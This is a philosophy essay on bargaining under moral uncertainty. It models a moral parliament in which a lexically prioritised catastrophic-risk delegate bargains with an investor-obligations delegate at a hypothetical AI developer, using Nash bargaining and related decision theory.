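# Bargaining with an uncompromising lexical delegate in a moral parliament

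## Moral uncertainty, moral parliaments and lexical priority

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which basic moral principles are correct, rather than about the facts. A person may know how many malaria nets £20 would buy and still not know how much she owes to distant strangers. One proposal for how she should act under this uncertainty is the moral parliament. She imagines an assembly of delegates for each moral theory, with more delegates for theories she thinks more probable, and does what the assembly would decide after bargaining and a vote. The proposal depends on delegates who can compromise, but some moral theories allow no compromise on their first priority, and it is not obvious how a parliament should treat their delegates.

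### An AI developer with two duties

Suppose a company develops AI systems, and its leaders give 20% credence to a theory on which not exposing the public to catastrophic risk comes before everything else. They give the other 80% to a theory on which the company has real obligations to its investors and should weigh them against other goods, including public safety. They must decide how many costly safety measures to adopt, such as longer testing before a release or tighter security around the models. They also face many smaller decisions with no bearing on catastrophic risk, such as where to open an office, what to charge universities and how much to give to charity. The first theory may still favour one answer over another on these secondary issues, but its top priority is not at stake.

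Real companies have written rules of roughly this form. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public benefit and the interests of those it affects (quoted in Lawfare). When OpenAI restructured into such a corporation in October 2025, the state's attorney general obtained an exception to this balancing. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), on safety and security issues directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) puts the same rule into the certificate of incorporation, and the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) considers it the most important of the 20 concessions the two states secured.

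The match with the fictional company is loose. OpenAI's mission is that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, which covers more than avoiding danger, so the directors may still have to balance different goals within it. The rule also applies fully no matter how confident anyone is in the morality behind it, whereas the fictional company's leaders think there is a one-in-five chance that safety comes first.

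### Credence, choiceworthiness and dictionary order

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020). A credence is the probability that an agent gives to a moral theory. The developer's credence in the non-endangerment theory, written p, is 0.2. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Some theories give choiceworthiness numerical values, so that one option can be slightly better than a second and far better than a third, while others only rank the options.

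Lexical priority ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "baby" because a comes before b, and nothing later in either word can change that. Second letters matter only when the first letters match. Let x be how well an option protects the public and y how well it does on everything else. Under a lexical ranking, the option (x, y) is at least as good as (x′, y′) if x is greater than x′, or if x equals x′ and y is at least as great as y′. A plan with nine safety measures that bankrupts the company therefore ranks above a plan with eight that makes it rich, provided the ninth measure reduces the risk at all. If two plans are equally safe, the more profitable one ranks higher.

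This differs from a flat ban on endangering anyone, which would be useless as a guide because almost everything people do carries some small risk of killing someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport. A lexical theory can at least rank the risky options, but it picks the least risky one whatever else is lost, which the entry also treats as implausible. A developer who was certain of the non-endangerment theory would pay any price for the smallest reduction in risk, and would close the company if that were safest. That is a fair reason to give the theory much less than full credence, but not to give it none, since it is not eccentric to think that a business may not gamble with other people's lives for money.

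### Two standard rules and where they fail

The simplest rule is to do what one's favourite theory recommends, meaning the theory in which one has the highest credence. This rule is easy to apply and doesn't require comparing the stakes across theories. Under it, the developer acts on the commercial theory in every decision. The non-endangerment theory has no influence at 20% credence and would have none at 49%, however grave the danger or cheap the remedy.

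The rule's verdict also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the leaders notice that their commercial theory comes in five versions, which differ on some remote question about creditors, and they divide its 80% evenly among them. Each version now has 16%, so the non-endangerment theory, still at 20%, becomes the favourite and determines every decision, though nobody has changed their mind about safety or investors. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended a version of the rule with Olle Torpman in 2014, gave it up for a different reason in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022). The rule can lead an agent to make a sequence of choices that every theory she takes seriously ranks below another sequence open to her.

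The main rival is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which handles moral theories as expected utility theory handles uncertain facts. For each option, one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. Unlike under the favourite-theory rule, a theory can count for more than its credence alone would suggest when a great deal is at stake on it. However, this method requires measuring choiceworthiness on a common scale across theories, and philosophers have no agreed way of doing so.

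In the developer's case, suppose skipping the last safety measure is 5 units better than not skipping it on the commercial theory, which has a credence of 80%, and M units worse than not skipping it on the non-endangerment theory, which has a credence of 20%. The expected choiceworthiness of skipping is then 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × M, or 4 − 0.2M, which is negative once M exceeds 20. If the secondary goods have no upper limit, any finite M misrepresents the non-endangerment theory, because enough of those goods would outweigh M, and a lexical theory doesn't allow that. M must therefore be infinite, which makes the expected choiceworthiness of skipping minus infinity whether the credence in the theory is 20% or one in a billion.

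MacAskill and colleagues discuss a case with this structure. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which he should obviously lie, and gives 1% credence to an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. That 1% is enough to rule out lying, because it gives lying an expected value of minus infinity. They add that Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, and then both options have an expected value of minus infinity. If an option has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, its expected value is undefined and the rule yields no recommendation. The developer's case is a problem for the rule even without a third theory. Skipping one safety measure and skipping all of them both have an expected value of minus infinity, so the rule ranks them equally,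 although skipping all of them is plainly worse on the non-endangerment theory.

Keeping two separate scores, one for the lexical priority and one for everything else, removes the infinities but leaves open where the rival theory's concerns belong. If the investors' claims go into the second score, safety takes priority at any positive credence, as before. If they go into the first, they can be traded off against safety, but someone has to supply the exchange rate. In Doug's case, MacAskill and colleagues suggest dividing his credence between the two placements. On their figures, he should lie as long as his credence in placing the rival concerns in the first score is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. This verdict is more sensible, but it depends on a small credence about how to line up two scales. They also suggest treating absolutist theories as mere rankings and combining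 those by a voting method, which is a step towards a parliament.

Philosophers call the underlying problem fanaticism. A theory with very low credence determines a decision because the stakes are enormous under that theory, even if they are finite. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. On a utilitarian theory with 99% credence, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. On a duty-based theory with 1% credence, the scores are −10,000 and −1,000. The expected totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the theory that is almost certainly correct favors going left. The duty-based theory would determine the choice until its credence fell to about one in 9,000.

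Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements for the rule. One averages the scores after trimming the extremes, which reduces fanaticism somewhat. The other ranks options by their credence-weighted median score, and they prove that it is not fanatical at all. With only two theories, though, the weighted median is the score from whichever theory has more than half the credence, so the developer would again follow the commercial theory and ignore the other.

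A credence of 20% is not very low, and many people would be content to let a one-in-five chance of a grave wrong decide whether the company buys one more safety measure. But the expected-choiceworthiness rule, applied to a lexical theory, would give the same answer if the leaders' credence dropped almost to zero. That may be a defect, though Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, doubt that such fanaticism is clearly objectionable or can be reasonably avoided. Neither rule will suit someone who wants a theory's influence to rise and fall with credence, because the non-endangerment theory has no influence under one rule until it becomes the favourite, and it decides the matter under the other at any credence above zero.

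### The parliament and the delegate who will not trade

Bostrom (2009), in a short blog post called *Moral uncertainty*, sketched an alternative that he had been working on with Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Bostrom expected that an agent with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism would live mostly selfishly but give some income to research on existential risks, because delegates of a less probable theory can win on the issues that matter most to them by conceding others. The model's attraction was that no single theory, not even the most probable one, would dictate everything. He offered it as a metaphor and admitted that it was "a bit under-determined". Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach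 to Moral Uncertainty*, gave the model its first formal write-up and dated the idea to a suggestion Bostrom made in 2006.

In a parliament of 100, the developer would have 20 delegates for non-endangerment and 80 for commercial obligations. Members of each bloc agree about everything, so it is simpler to speak of one non-endangerment delegate and one commercial-obligations delegate with unequal weights. If the two sides only voted, the 80 would win every motion and the parliament would give the same results as the favourite-theory rule. The results can differ only if the delegates bargain and the voting rule gives the larger side a reason to do so. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They also argue that a parliament resists fanaticism, since credence alone fixes the number of seats and a theory cannot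 gain more seats by treating every issue as momentous.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives an example of what bargaining can add. Jane is giving away her savings and is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. Total utilitarianism favours a fertility charity because more happy people make the world better, while anti-natalism favours a contraception charity because it is better that fewer people are born. If she splits the money between these charities, the two gifts cancel out. Both theories rank malaria nets below their own first choice but well above achieving nothing, so if their representatives could strike a deal, they would spend all the money on nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues hold that an approach built on such deals dissolves the problem of fanaticism.

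Deals are harder to find with a lexical delegate. It can accept less than full safety when the alternative is even less safe, but it won't give up any safety for gains on other issues. If the commercial-obligations delegate offered it the whole charity budget and every other secondary issue in exchange for dropping one safety measure, it would refuse. It would also hand over all those issues for the slightest reduction in risk. Most bargaining relies on each side being willing to trade at some rate between these extremes.

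Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's mathematical model of the negotiation also requires every delegate to trade one concern against another at some rate. They use the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, and they assume that every theory obeys the axioms of expected utility. They concede that some theories do not, and that they do not know how to do without the assumption. A lexical theory violates the continuity axiom, which requires that a small enough change in the probabilities not reverse a preference. The lexical delegate picks the more profitable of two equally safe plans, but it switches to the other if the first gains even a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe.

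It is hard to predict whom this favours. A delegate that refuses to compromise may hold out for nearly everything it wants, in which case the bargaining would reintroduce fanaticism. Or, because it would give up anything else for a little more safety, it may end up with one extra safety measure and no say in other matters. The question is whether a moral parliament can include such a delegate at all and, if so, whether the delegate wins more than its credence warrants.

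## Describing what each delegate wants

To work out what a delegate would accept, we first have to specify how it ranks the possible results. This takes some care for the non-endangerment delegate, because "safety comes first" fits several rankings that differ even on whether a modest safety measure is worth having.

### What it is to endanger someone

Most people would say that a driver who speeds past a school wrongs the children there even if she harms nobody. Philosophers of risk disagree about how she wrongs them. David McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), argues that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, so the driver infringes a right whether or not an accident follows. John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), argues that she wrongs the children by reducing their autonomy, because she takes away safe options they would otherwise have had.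 Sven Ove Hansson accepts a risk only if it belongs to a "persistently justice-seeking" social system. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, objects that Hansson never explains what makes a risk part of such a system, which an AI developer would need to know.

None of these accounts gives the duty lexical priority. Good enough reasons can override it, because otherwise it would forbid ordinary careful driving. The non-endangerment theory adds that commercial gain is never a good enough reason to risk a catastrophe. Limiting the claim to catastrophes makes it easier to believe, since few people would give the same priority to preventing sprained ankles.

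The theory must also specify whose risks count. Suppose the company expects a less careful rival to take over its customers if it withdraws. Withdrawing would eliminate the danger the company creates but might increase the total danger to the public. Lee-Stronach notices the same ambiguity in a duty to cure headaches, which could require people to cure as many as they can themselves or to do whatever leads to the fewest headaches overall. In the running case, the duty covers only the danger the company itself creates. A delegate who counted the total danger might well vote to race ahead of the rival, and would need a different model.

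### Three kinds of uncompromising delegate

Suppose an expensive security measure would cut the chance that the company's next model causes a catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. The non-endangerment delegate's vote on the measure depends on which of three attitudes it takes to risk.

A minimiser puts any reduction in risk above everything else. It insists on this measure whatever must be given up for it, and would then insist equally on another that cut the risk from 0.9% to 0.89%. It has an opinion whenever somebody can estimate the risks. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) describes a doctor choosing between three drugs. Each would cure a fatal disease but might kill the patient, with probabilities of 20%, 1% and almost zero. A minimiser picks the third drug.

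A threshold delegate cares only that the risk stays below some line. If the line is at 2%, the risk is already below it, and the delegate sees no safety reason to buy the measure. It might even vote against it to save money for a secondary issue. If the line is at 0.95%, the measure brings the risk below it, and the delegate is as stubborn as the minimiser. If the line is at 0.5%, the risk is too high with or without the measure, and a strict threshold delegate is again indifferent. This seems perverse, because most people who believe in such a line would also want to get as close to it as possible.

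An absolute prohibitionist thinks it is wrong to run any risk of catastrophe. It objects equally to a 1% risk and a 0.9% risk, so it has no preference about the measure that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9%. Only dropping the project would satisfy it, assuming that this really brings the risk to zero. Such a flat ban gives no guidance when every option is risky.

Lee-Stronach thinks that few people who sound like absolute prohibitionists really are. Someone might hold that playing Russian roulette on another person is always wrong. But if forced to do it with either five or six bullets in a six-chamber revolver, they should choose five, because that gives the victim a chance of surviving. They can rank one choice as worse while still calling both wrong, and can feel shame or owe compensation afterwards. *Morality, Uncertainty* also gives a formal reason to allow this ranking. Suppose a theory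 prohibits acts purely for their own features, without comparing them to the alternatives. If it has a verdict on every act, and permits some risky acts but not others, then in some forced choice it will fail to favour the less wrongful of two otherwise equally good acts.

A prohibitionist who accepts the ranking becomes a minimiser, while one who rejects it can bargain only over whether the project goes ahead. The useful comparison is therefore between the minimiser and the threshold delegate.

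For completeness, Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) includes one more possible attitude, in which a delegate applies its absolute priority only when a catastrophe is certain. Because hardly anything is certain, this delegate would almost never object, and including it would make almost no difference.

### The minimiser's other values

If the non-endangerment delegate is a minimiser, its views on secondary issues will almost never affect its choices, because two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk. Even the choice of office might slightly affect security.

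Lee-Stronach illustrates the difficulty with an official who must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy the extra speed, but in her view no amount of enjoyment could justify a pedestrian's death. In one version of the case, raising the limit carries a 0.1% chance of an outcome that scores −1,000 for public safety, and keeping it carries a 45% chance of one that scores −2. The expected scores are −1 for raising the limit and −0.9 for keeping it, so she has to keep it, however many passengers would enjoy the extra speed.

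One response is that there is nothing unreasonable about this. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, point out that refusing to cross a busy street to get a bargain isn't irrational just because other people do it. Beckstead and Thomas (2021), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of risky prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory chases enormous gains at terrible odds. A timid one gives up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, and a non-transitive one allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The minimiser is timid. The fact that every theory has at least one of these problems is some defence of it, but little help to a company that has to pay for the timidity.

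A more popular response is to ignore very improbable outcomes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists eight works that make absolutist theories usable in this way. Lee-Stronach's version has a principled way of choosing the cut-off. An official should adopt whichever cut-off, followed as a policy, does most for public safety, because investigating every conspiracy theory would leave her less time for real dangers. If she ignores probabilities below 1%, she ignores the 0.1% possibility. Raising the limit then scores 0 for safety and keeping it scores −0.9, so she raises it.

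Alarmingly, a cut-off at odds of 1 to 99 would also lead the AI developer to treat a 0.9% risk of catastrophe, with odds of about 1 to 110, as no risk at all. Lee-Stronach chose 1 to 99 only as an illustration and wants the cut-off to depend on the stakes, so the company would presumably use a far lower one. The larger problem is that safety is also the reason for having a cut-off, and if the company already has a decent estimate of a 0.9% risk, ignoring it makes nobody safer. The policy spares the minimiser from worrying about far-fetched scenarios, but it doesn't let investors' claims influence the decision. Lee-Stronach also concedes that more capable agents might keep track of very small probabilities, in which case the original difficulty would return.

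Smith raises the further problem that the size of a risk depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If 10 pills in a pile of 10 million are poisoned and the rest are good for headaches, giving a friend a random pill carries a one in a million chance of poisoning them. Under a policy of ignoring any outcome less likely than one in 5 million, this risk counts if poisoning the friend is treated as one outcome. If each poisoned pill is treated as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million, and all of them are ignored. A company could dismiss a 1% risk of catastrophe in the same way by splitting it into 1,000 scenarios, each with a probability of 0.001%. Lee-Stronach's use of odds rather than probabilities prevents the absurd result that every outcome is ignored, but Smith shows that finer divisions can still change the answer.

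Smith would instead ask how much explanation an outcome would need. If a sober driver in a working car has a fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy, we would expect an explanation, because something unusual must have happened. If someone picks at random from a pile that contains poisoned pills and gets one, nothing needs explaining, however large the pile. Splitting an outcome into smaller parts doesn't make it need more explanation, so the trick no longer works. This seems a better test for the developer. If the company released a model with a known security flaw and somebody exploited it, that would need no special explanation, so the company couldn't call the risk negligible. With either test, though, the delegate is a minimiser only for risks that are large enough to count, and below that point it behaves like a threshold delegate.

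Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, instead defend absolutism with ordinary expected utility theory. Lee-Stronach's thesis shows how this can work. Saving a life is worth 10 units. Each headache cured is worth a little less than the one before, and the total approaches 10 but never reaches it. Saving a life is therefore better than curing any number of headaches when both are certain. But if a donation to a malaria charity has only a 1% chance of saving a life, its expected value is 0.1, and curing enough headaches to be worth 5 is better. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, call this kind of approach more promising than treating lives as infinitely more important, which they consider untenable.

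Smith objects that the ceiling puts a different value on different people's wellbeing, because the last person cured counts for less than the first. The ceiling also makes the right choice depend on whether earlier cures still count toward it. If they don't, the donor who chose headaches should choose them again when she receives another $1,000. If they do, she should choose the malaria charity. Lee-Stronach suggests counting earlier cures when the same people's claims are still competing for her help.

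For a parliament, the more important consequence is that such a delegate is willing to trade. If a catastrophe is worth −10, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.01, and the delegate would give up the security measure for secondary goods worth slightly more than that. If the total value of all secondary goods were capped at 0.005, no offer would be enough, but the delegate would still trade away a cut of 0.01 percentage points, which is worth only 0.001. It is a balancing delegate with very strong views about safety, and standard bargaining theory can handle it. Somebody who believes that a business may not gamble with lives for money might not accept it as their representative.

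### When acceptable risks add up

The threshold delegate leaves much room for other values, but it has to explain what happens when a company takes many risks that are each below the threshold. Jackson and Smith raised the problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), using the example of a skier who is about to kill several people, perhaps intentionally. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose that killing the skier is absolutely wrong if the threat is unintentional, and that one must be 95% sure it is intentional before shooting. With two such skiers and 96% confidence about each, shooting either one is permissible. But if the two cases are independent, one can be only about 92% sure that both threats are intentional, so shooting both seems to be forbidden.

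Huemer generalises the point to every lexical theory with a threshold. If A is acceptable whether or not one does B, and B is acceptable whether or not one does A, then doing both should be acceptable. The threshold delegate violates this principle. Suppose its threshold is a 1% risk of catastrophe, and the company releases ten models, each with an independent 0.9% risk. The delegate approves every release, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.991¹⁰, or about 8.6%, which is above its threshold.

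Huemer thinks the obvious remedy, applying the limit to total risk, leads to absurd results in criminal justice. A court system that convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted risk would still exceed the limit after enough trials. If each jury counted only its own convictions, one that had previously convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% confidence in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95%. If juries counted everyone's convictions, the standard of proof would approach certainty as the courts heard more cases.

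Another remedy is to limit the risk to each individual instead. Courts almost certainly punish some innocent people every year, but the risk to any particular person is small. Huemer replies with the example of a soldier who could end a just war in several ways, including shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian and letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the most risk one may impose on any innocent person is 10%, the soldier has to destroy the city. The remedy would also do little for the AI developer, because a catastrophe that hits nearly everyone imposes almost as much risk on each individual as on the public as a whole, and the risk from ten releases would add up for each person too.

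Lee-Stronach argues that the paradox arises because the duty isn't fully specified, and that the theory gives one answer once it is. Suppose pedestrians are unlikely to be careless on weekdays and unlikely to be careless at weekends, but rather likely to be careless at one time or the other. Whether the official may raise the speed limit then depends on which risk her duty requires her to consider. If particular groups bear the risk at particular times, such as children at weekends, she may have to consider each period separately. If the danger is spread across the whole population, as with a nuclear disaster, she may need to consider only the chance that it happens at all.

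That suggests a limit on the total for catastrophic AI risk. Huemer's objection has less force here than in the courts, because a developer makes a handful of major releases rather than millions. With a total limit of 5%, it could release five models at 0.9% each, for a combined risk of about 4.4%, but a sixth would raise the total to 5.3%. This limit is workable but uncomfortable, because the delegate would block the sixth model even if it were safer than any of the first five would have been at a smaller company. Somebody also has to decide when the count begins, and it is hard to see a moral reason to choose one date over another.

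### What the company owes its investors

The commercial-obligations delegate speaks for people who gave the company money on certain terms. They are entitled to honest information about the business, and to managers who try to make it succeed and don't spend the money on themselves. They are not entitled to a profit. These obligations resemble promises. Most people think promises matter but can give way to something more important, so the delegate is willing to balance these obligations against other goods.

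They also have limits that don't depend on balancing. Investors have no right to endanger strangers, so they can't give managers that right by hiring them. Similarly, Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote in a 2011 ruling on Massey Energy, a coal company whose mine had exploded the previous year and killed 29 workers, that directors cannot be loyal to a company by knowingly having it break the law for profit. Investors who knew from the start that safety might come before their returns, as under the rule in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, also have less reason to complain when it does.

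The duty to investors stops where wrongful danger begins, but the two delegates disagree about which dangers are wrongful. The commercial delegate agrees that the company may not release a model that will probably cause a disaster. It denies that raising the risk from 0.9% to 1% is always wrong, regardless of the benefit, and in most places no law settles the matter. It would accept the security measure if it cost little enough, partly because a catastrophe would ruin the investors too.

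### The preferences in symbols

The model of the company from here on is an illustration with invented numbers. It describes every possible agreement with two quantities, each from 0 to 1. The safety share, s, is how much of its top priority the non-endangerment delegate gets, and t is the share of the secondary issues decided in its favor.

For a minimiser, s is the share of the attainable risk reduction that the company carries out. Suppose the risk is 1% with no extra measures and 0.5% with all of them. The security measure removes 0.1 of the 0.5 percentage points that the company could remove, so adopting it alone gives s = 0.2. Adopting every measure gives s = 1 but still leaves a risk of 0.5%. If the company also considered closing down, which would bring the risk to zero, the security measure alone would give s = 0.1. Anyone using the model therefore has to settle the list of options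 first.

For a threshold delegate, s is the chance that the company respects the line. If everyone knew the exact risk, s could only be 0 or 1, but in practice the company has only estimates. Its leaders might think there is a 60% chance that a thorough outside assessment would put the risk below the line, and a 75% chance if they adopt the measure, so adopting it would raise s from 0.6 to 0.75. While there is any doubt, this delegate pushes for a higher s as hard as a minimiser does. Once the company is certain to respect the line, many plans have s = 1, and the threshold delegate can choose among them by t. A minimiser reaches s = 1 only when the company has adopted every useful measure.

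Both kinds of delegate rank agreements in dictionary order, by s and then by t. An agreement with s = 0.5 and t = 0 therefore beats one with s = 0.49 and t = 1. When an agreement involves chance, they compare the expected values of s and use the expected values of t to break ties. No ordinary utility function can represent this ranking, so these delegates don't fit directly into a standard bargaining formula.

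The commercial delegate is easier to describe. Its value for an agreement is

v = a(1 − s) + b(1 − t).

Here a is how much full safety would reduce the delegate's payoff v, and b is how much losing every secondary issue would reduce it. The payoff is highest, at v = a + b, when the company adopts none of the disputed safety measures and the delegate wins every secondary issue. It is zero when s and t are both 1. Multiplying a and b by the same positive number doesn't change the delegate's preferences, so only the ratio b/a matters.

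Suppose a is 10 and b is 5, so the ratio is 0.5. At s = 0.2 and t = 0.5, the commercial delegate gets 8 + 2.5 = 10.5. Raising s to 0.4 would reduce that by 2, and lowering t to 0.1 would restore it, since 6 + 4.5 is also 10.5. The commercial delegate would gain from the exchange if t fell below 0.1. The non-endangerment delegate would accept a fall in t to 0.1, or even to 0, in return for this rise in s.

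The formula makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that every unit of safety costs the same, although a company would normally buy the cheap measures first, and the last ones would be ruinously expensive. It also covers only measures that the two delegates disagree about. If a measure is worth its price to the commercial delegate, because it prevents lawsuits or because that delegate also gives some weight to the public, both delegates want it and the company should adopt it. The same applies to secondary issues on which they agree. Finally, using a single t assumes that both delegates give the remaining secondary issues the same relative importance. If one cares mostly about charity and the other about prices, both could do better than the formula suggests.

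## Fitting a lexical delegate into the Nash bargaining formula

The Nash bargaining formula requires a number for how much each party gains from each possible agreement. The commercial delegate can supply one because its payoff v is an ordinary utility function, but the non-endangerment delegate has only a dictionary ordering. Several methods can turn that ordering into an agreement, and they give very different weight to the leaders' credence.

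### The product of gains

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, the moral theories are the bargainers. The model needs a set of options, the agent's credence in each theory, and a number for how choiceworthy each option is on each theory. It also needs a disagreement point, the outcome assumed to follow if the bargainers reach no agreement. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so no fact settles what this outcome would be, and someone has to choose it.

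Let u be the non-endangerment delegate's utility, supposing for now that it has one, and let u_d and v_d be what the two delegates get at the disagreement point. The asymmetric Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

(u − u_d)ᵖ × (v − v_d)¹⁻ᵖ

among those that neither delegate ranks below disagreement. Nash's original version has no exponents and treats the parties equally. With p = 0.2, the exponents are 0.2 and 0.8. A 4% increase in the non-endangerment delegate's gain then raises the product by about 0.8%, which is also roughly what a 1% cut in the commercial delegate's gain takes off. The commercial delegate therefore gives up 1% of its gain only where this increases the other side's gain by at least 4%.

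These exponents suit a parliament of 100 because they select the same agreement as 20 non-endangerment delegates and 80 commercial delegates bargaining individually with equal weight. The product would then contain the first gain 20 times and the second 80 times. However, Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, considers the choice of the asymmetric version undermotivated.

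Unlike maximising expected choiceworthiness, the Nash formula doesn't require a common scale for different theories. If we multiplied u by 1,000, every option's product would rise by the same factor of about 4, so the ranking would stay the same. Adding a constant to u has no effect either, because the constant cancels when we subtract u_d.

The favourite-theory rule gave different answers depending on how the leaders counted versions of the commercial theory. In the Nash formula, five versions with 16% credence each contribute five factors with an exponent of 0.16. If the versions agree about the options at hand, these multiply to a single factor with an exponent of 0.8, so splitting the theory doesn't change the result.

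### Nash's axioms

The reason for multiplying gains isn't obvious. Osborne and Rubinstein, in *The Nash Solution*, a chapter of their textbook *A Course in Game Theory*, call the product a technical device with no straightforward interpretation. Nash justified it indirectly, by listing conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proving that only this solution meets them all.

- **Efficiency:** no other available agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
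- **Symmetry:** if the parties' situations are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance:** the agreement doesn't depend on the units or the zero point of either party's utility.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if the parties would choose some agreement from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still contains it, provided the disagreement point stays the same.

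The asymmetric version drops the symmetry condition, because a theory with 20% credence and one with 80% are not interchangeable. The remaining conditions do not determine the weights, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set them equal to the credences.

The last condition is the most controversial. Suppose the delegates would adopt four of ten safety measures, but then learn that the five most ambitious are technically impossible. Under Nash's condition they still adopt four, although the non-endangerment delegate could now get at most five. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that a party's aspirations may depend on the best result it could get. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote a similar objection from William Thomson, who asks why a compromise shouldn't move against a party when most of the lost options favoured it.

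Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't insist on the condition, but they find a weaker one compelling. An option should make no difference if another available option is better for everyone. In their example, Abdullah is choosing among grant applications, and his credence is split between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. One applicant wants to study migraines by injecting rats with huge numbers of randomly chosen chemicals. Both theories prefer one of the other applications, so Abdullah should choose as if this one had not been submitted. The Nash formula satisfies this weaker condition as long as the worse option doesn't change the disagreement point.

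### Why a lexical delegate has no utility function

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's utilities have to rank lotteries as well as outcomes that are certain. A lottery's utility must be the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The lexical delegate violates this requirement.

Suppose the non-endangerment delegate is comparing three agreements. A gives it full safety and no secondary issues (s = 1, t = 0), B gives it half of the attainable safety and every secondary issue (s = 0.5, t = 1), and C gives it half of the safety and no secondary issues (s = 0.5, t = 0). The delegate prefers A to B and B to C. If it had a utility function with A at 1 and C at 0, B would lie somewhere in between, say at 0.3. A lottery with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C would then be as good as B. But the lottery has an expected safety share of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for B, so the delegate prefers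 the lottery.

Choosing a smaller number for B doesn't help. If a lottery between A and C gives A with probability q, its expected safety share is 0.5 + 0.5q, so the lottery is better than B whenever q is above zero. When q is zero, the lottery is C, which is worse than B. No lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B, so no number for B is correct.

The delegate's preferences violate continuity, an axiom that Osborne and Rubinstein include in their definition of a bargaining problem. Even without lotteries, no utility function can represent these preferences if s and t can take any value from 0 to 1. For every value of s, the utility of (s, 1) would have to be higher than that of (s, 0), which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different values of s can't overlap, and each contains at least one fraction. There are more values of s than there are fractions, so the gaps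 can't all fit on the number line. With a short list of plans, the delegate could number them in order of preference, but the Nash product depends on the distances between the numbers, which the ordering doesn't determine.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that this problem doesn't arise, and they point out that maximising expected choiceworthiness needs the same assumption. Lloyd regards the assumption as a significant disadvantage of their approach, because it means the formula doesn't apply to anyone with any credence in a theory that violates the axioms of expected utility. Taken literally, this means that even a one-in-a-billion credence in the non-endangerment theory would stop the developer from using the formula.

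### Letting the value of safety grow

A simple way around this is to replace the lexical delegate with a stubborn balancing delegate and make it increasingly stubborn. Suppose its utility is u = Ms + t, where M is a positive number. It would then give up all the secondary issues for an increase in s of more than 1/M, which is one hundredth of the attainable safety when M = 100. For any two agreements with different safety shares, the balancing delegate ranks them as the lexical delegate does if M is large enough, but no single M is large enough for every pair.

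With this utility, the quantity to maximise is

(M(s − s_d) + (t − t_d))ᵖ × (v − v_d)¹⁻ᵖ.

Dividing it by Mᵖ doesn't affect which agreement is best, and gives

(s − s_d + (t − t_d)/M)ᵖ × (v − v_d)¹⁻ᵖ.

As M grows, the term with t in the first bracket shrinks to nothing, leaving

(s − s_d)ᵖ × (v − v_d)¹⁻ᵖ.

M cancels in the Nash bargaining formula because the formula ignores the scale of each party's utility, so the non-endangerment theory's influence still depends on p. When the leaders maximised expected choiceworthiness, by contrast, a large enough M let the theory determine the decision at any positive credence.

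The delegate does worse on the secondary issues as a result. In the limit, t no longer adds to its gain but still reduces the commercial delegate's, so the best agreement always has t = 0. A delegate with a large but finite M would fare much the same. With a = 10 and b = 5 as before, the commercial delegate loses twice as much from a unit of safety as from a unit of secondary issues. Once M is above 2, the delegate therefore gains more from safety for the same loss to the commercial delegate, and every efficient agreement short of full safety has t = 0. A higher M mainly reduces the compensation that the delegate needs for secondary issues it would have won without an agreement. If t_d is 0.4, giving it up matters as much to the delegate as losing 0.02 of s when M is 20, and doesn't matter at all in the limit.

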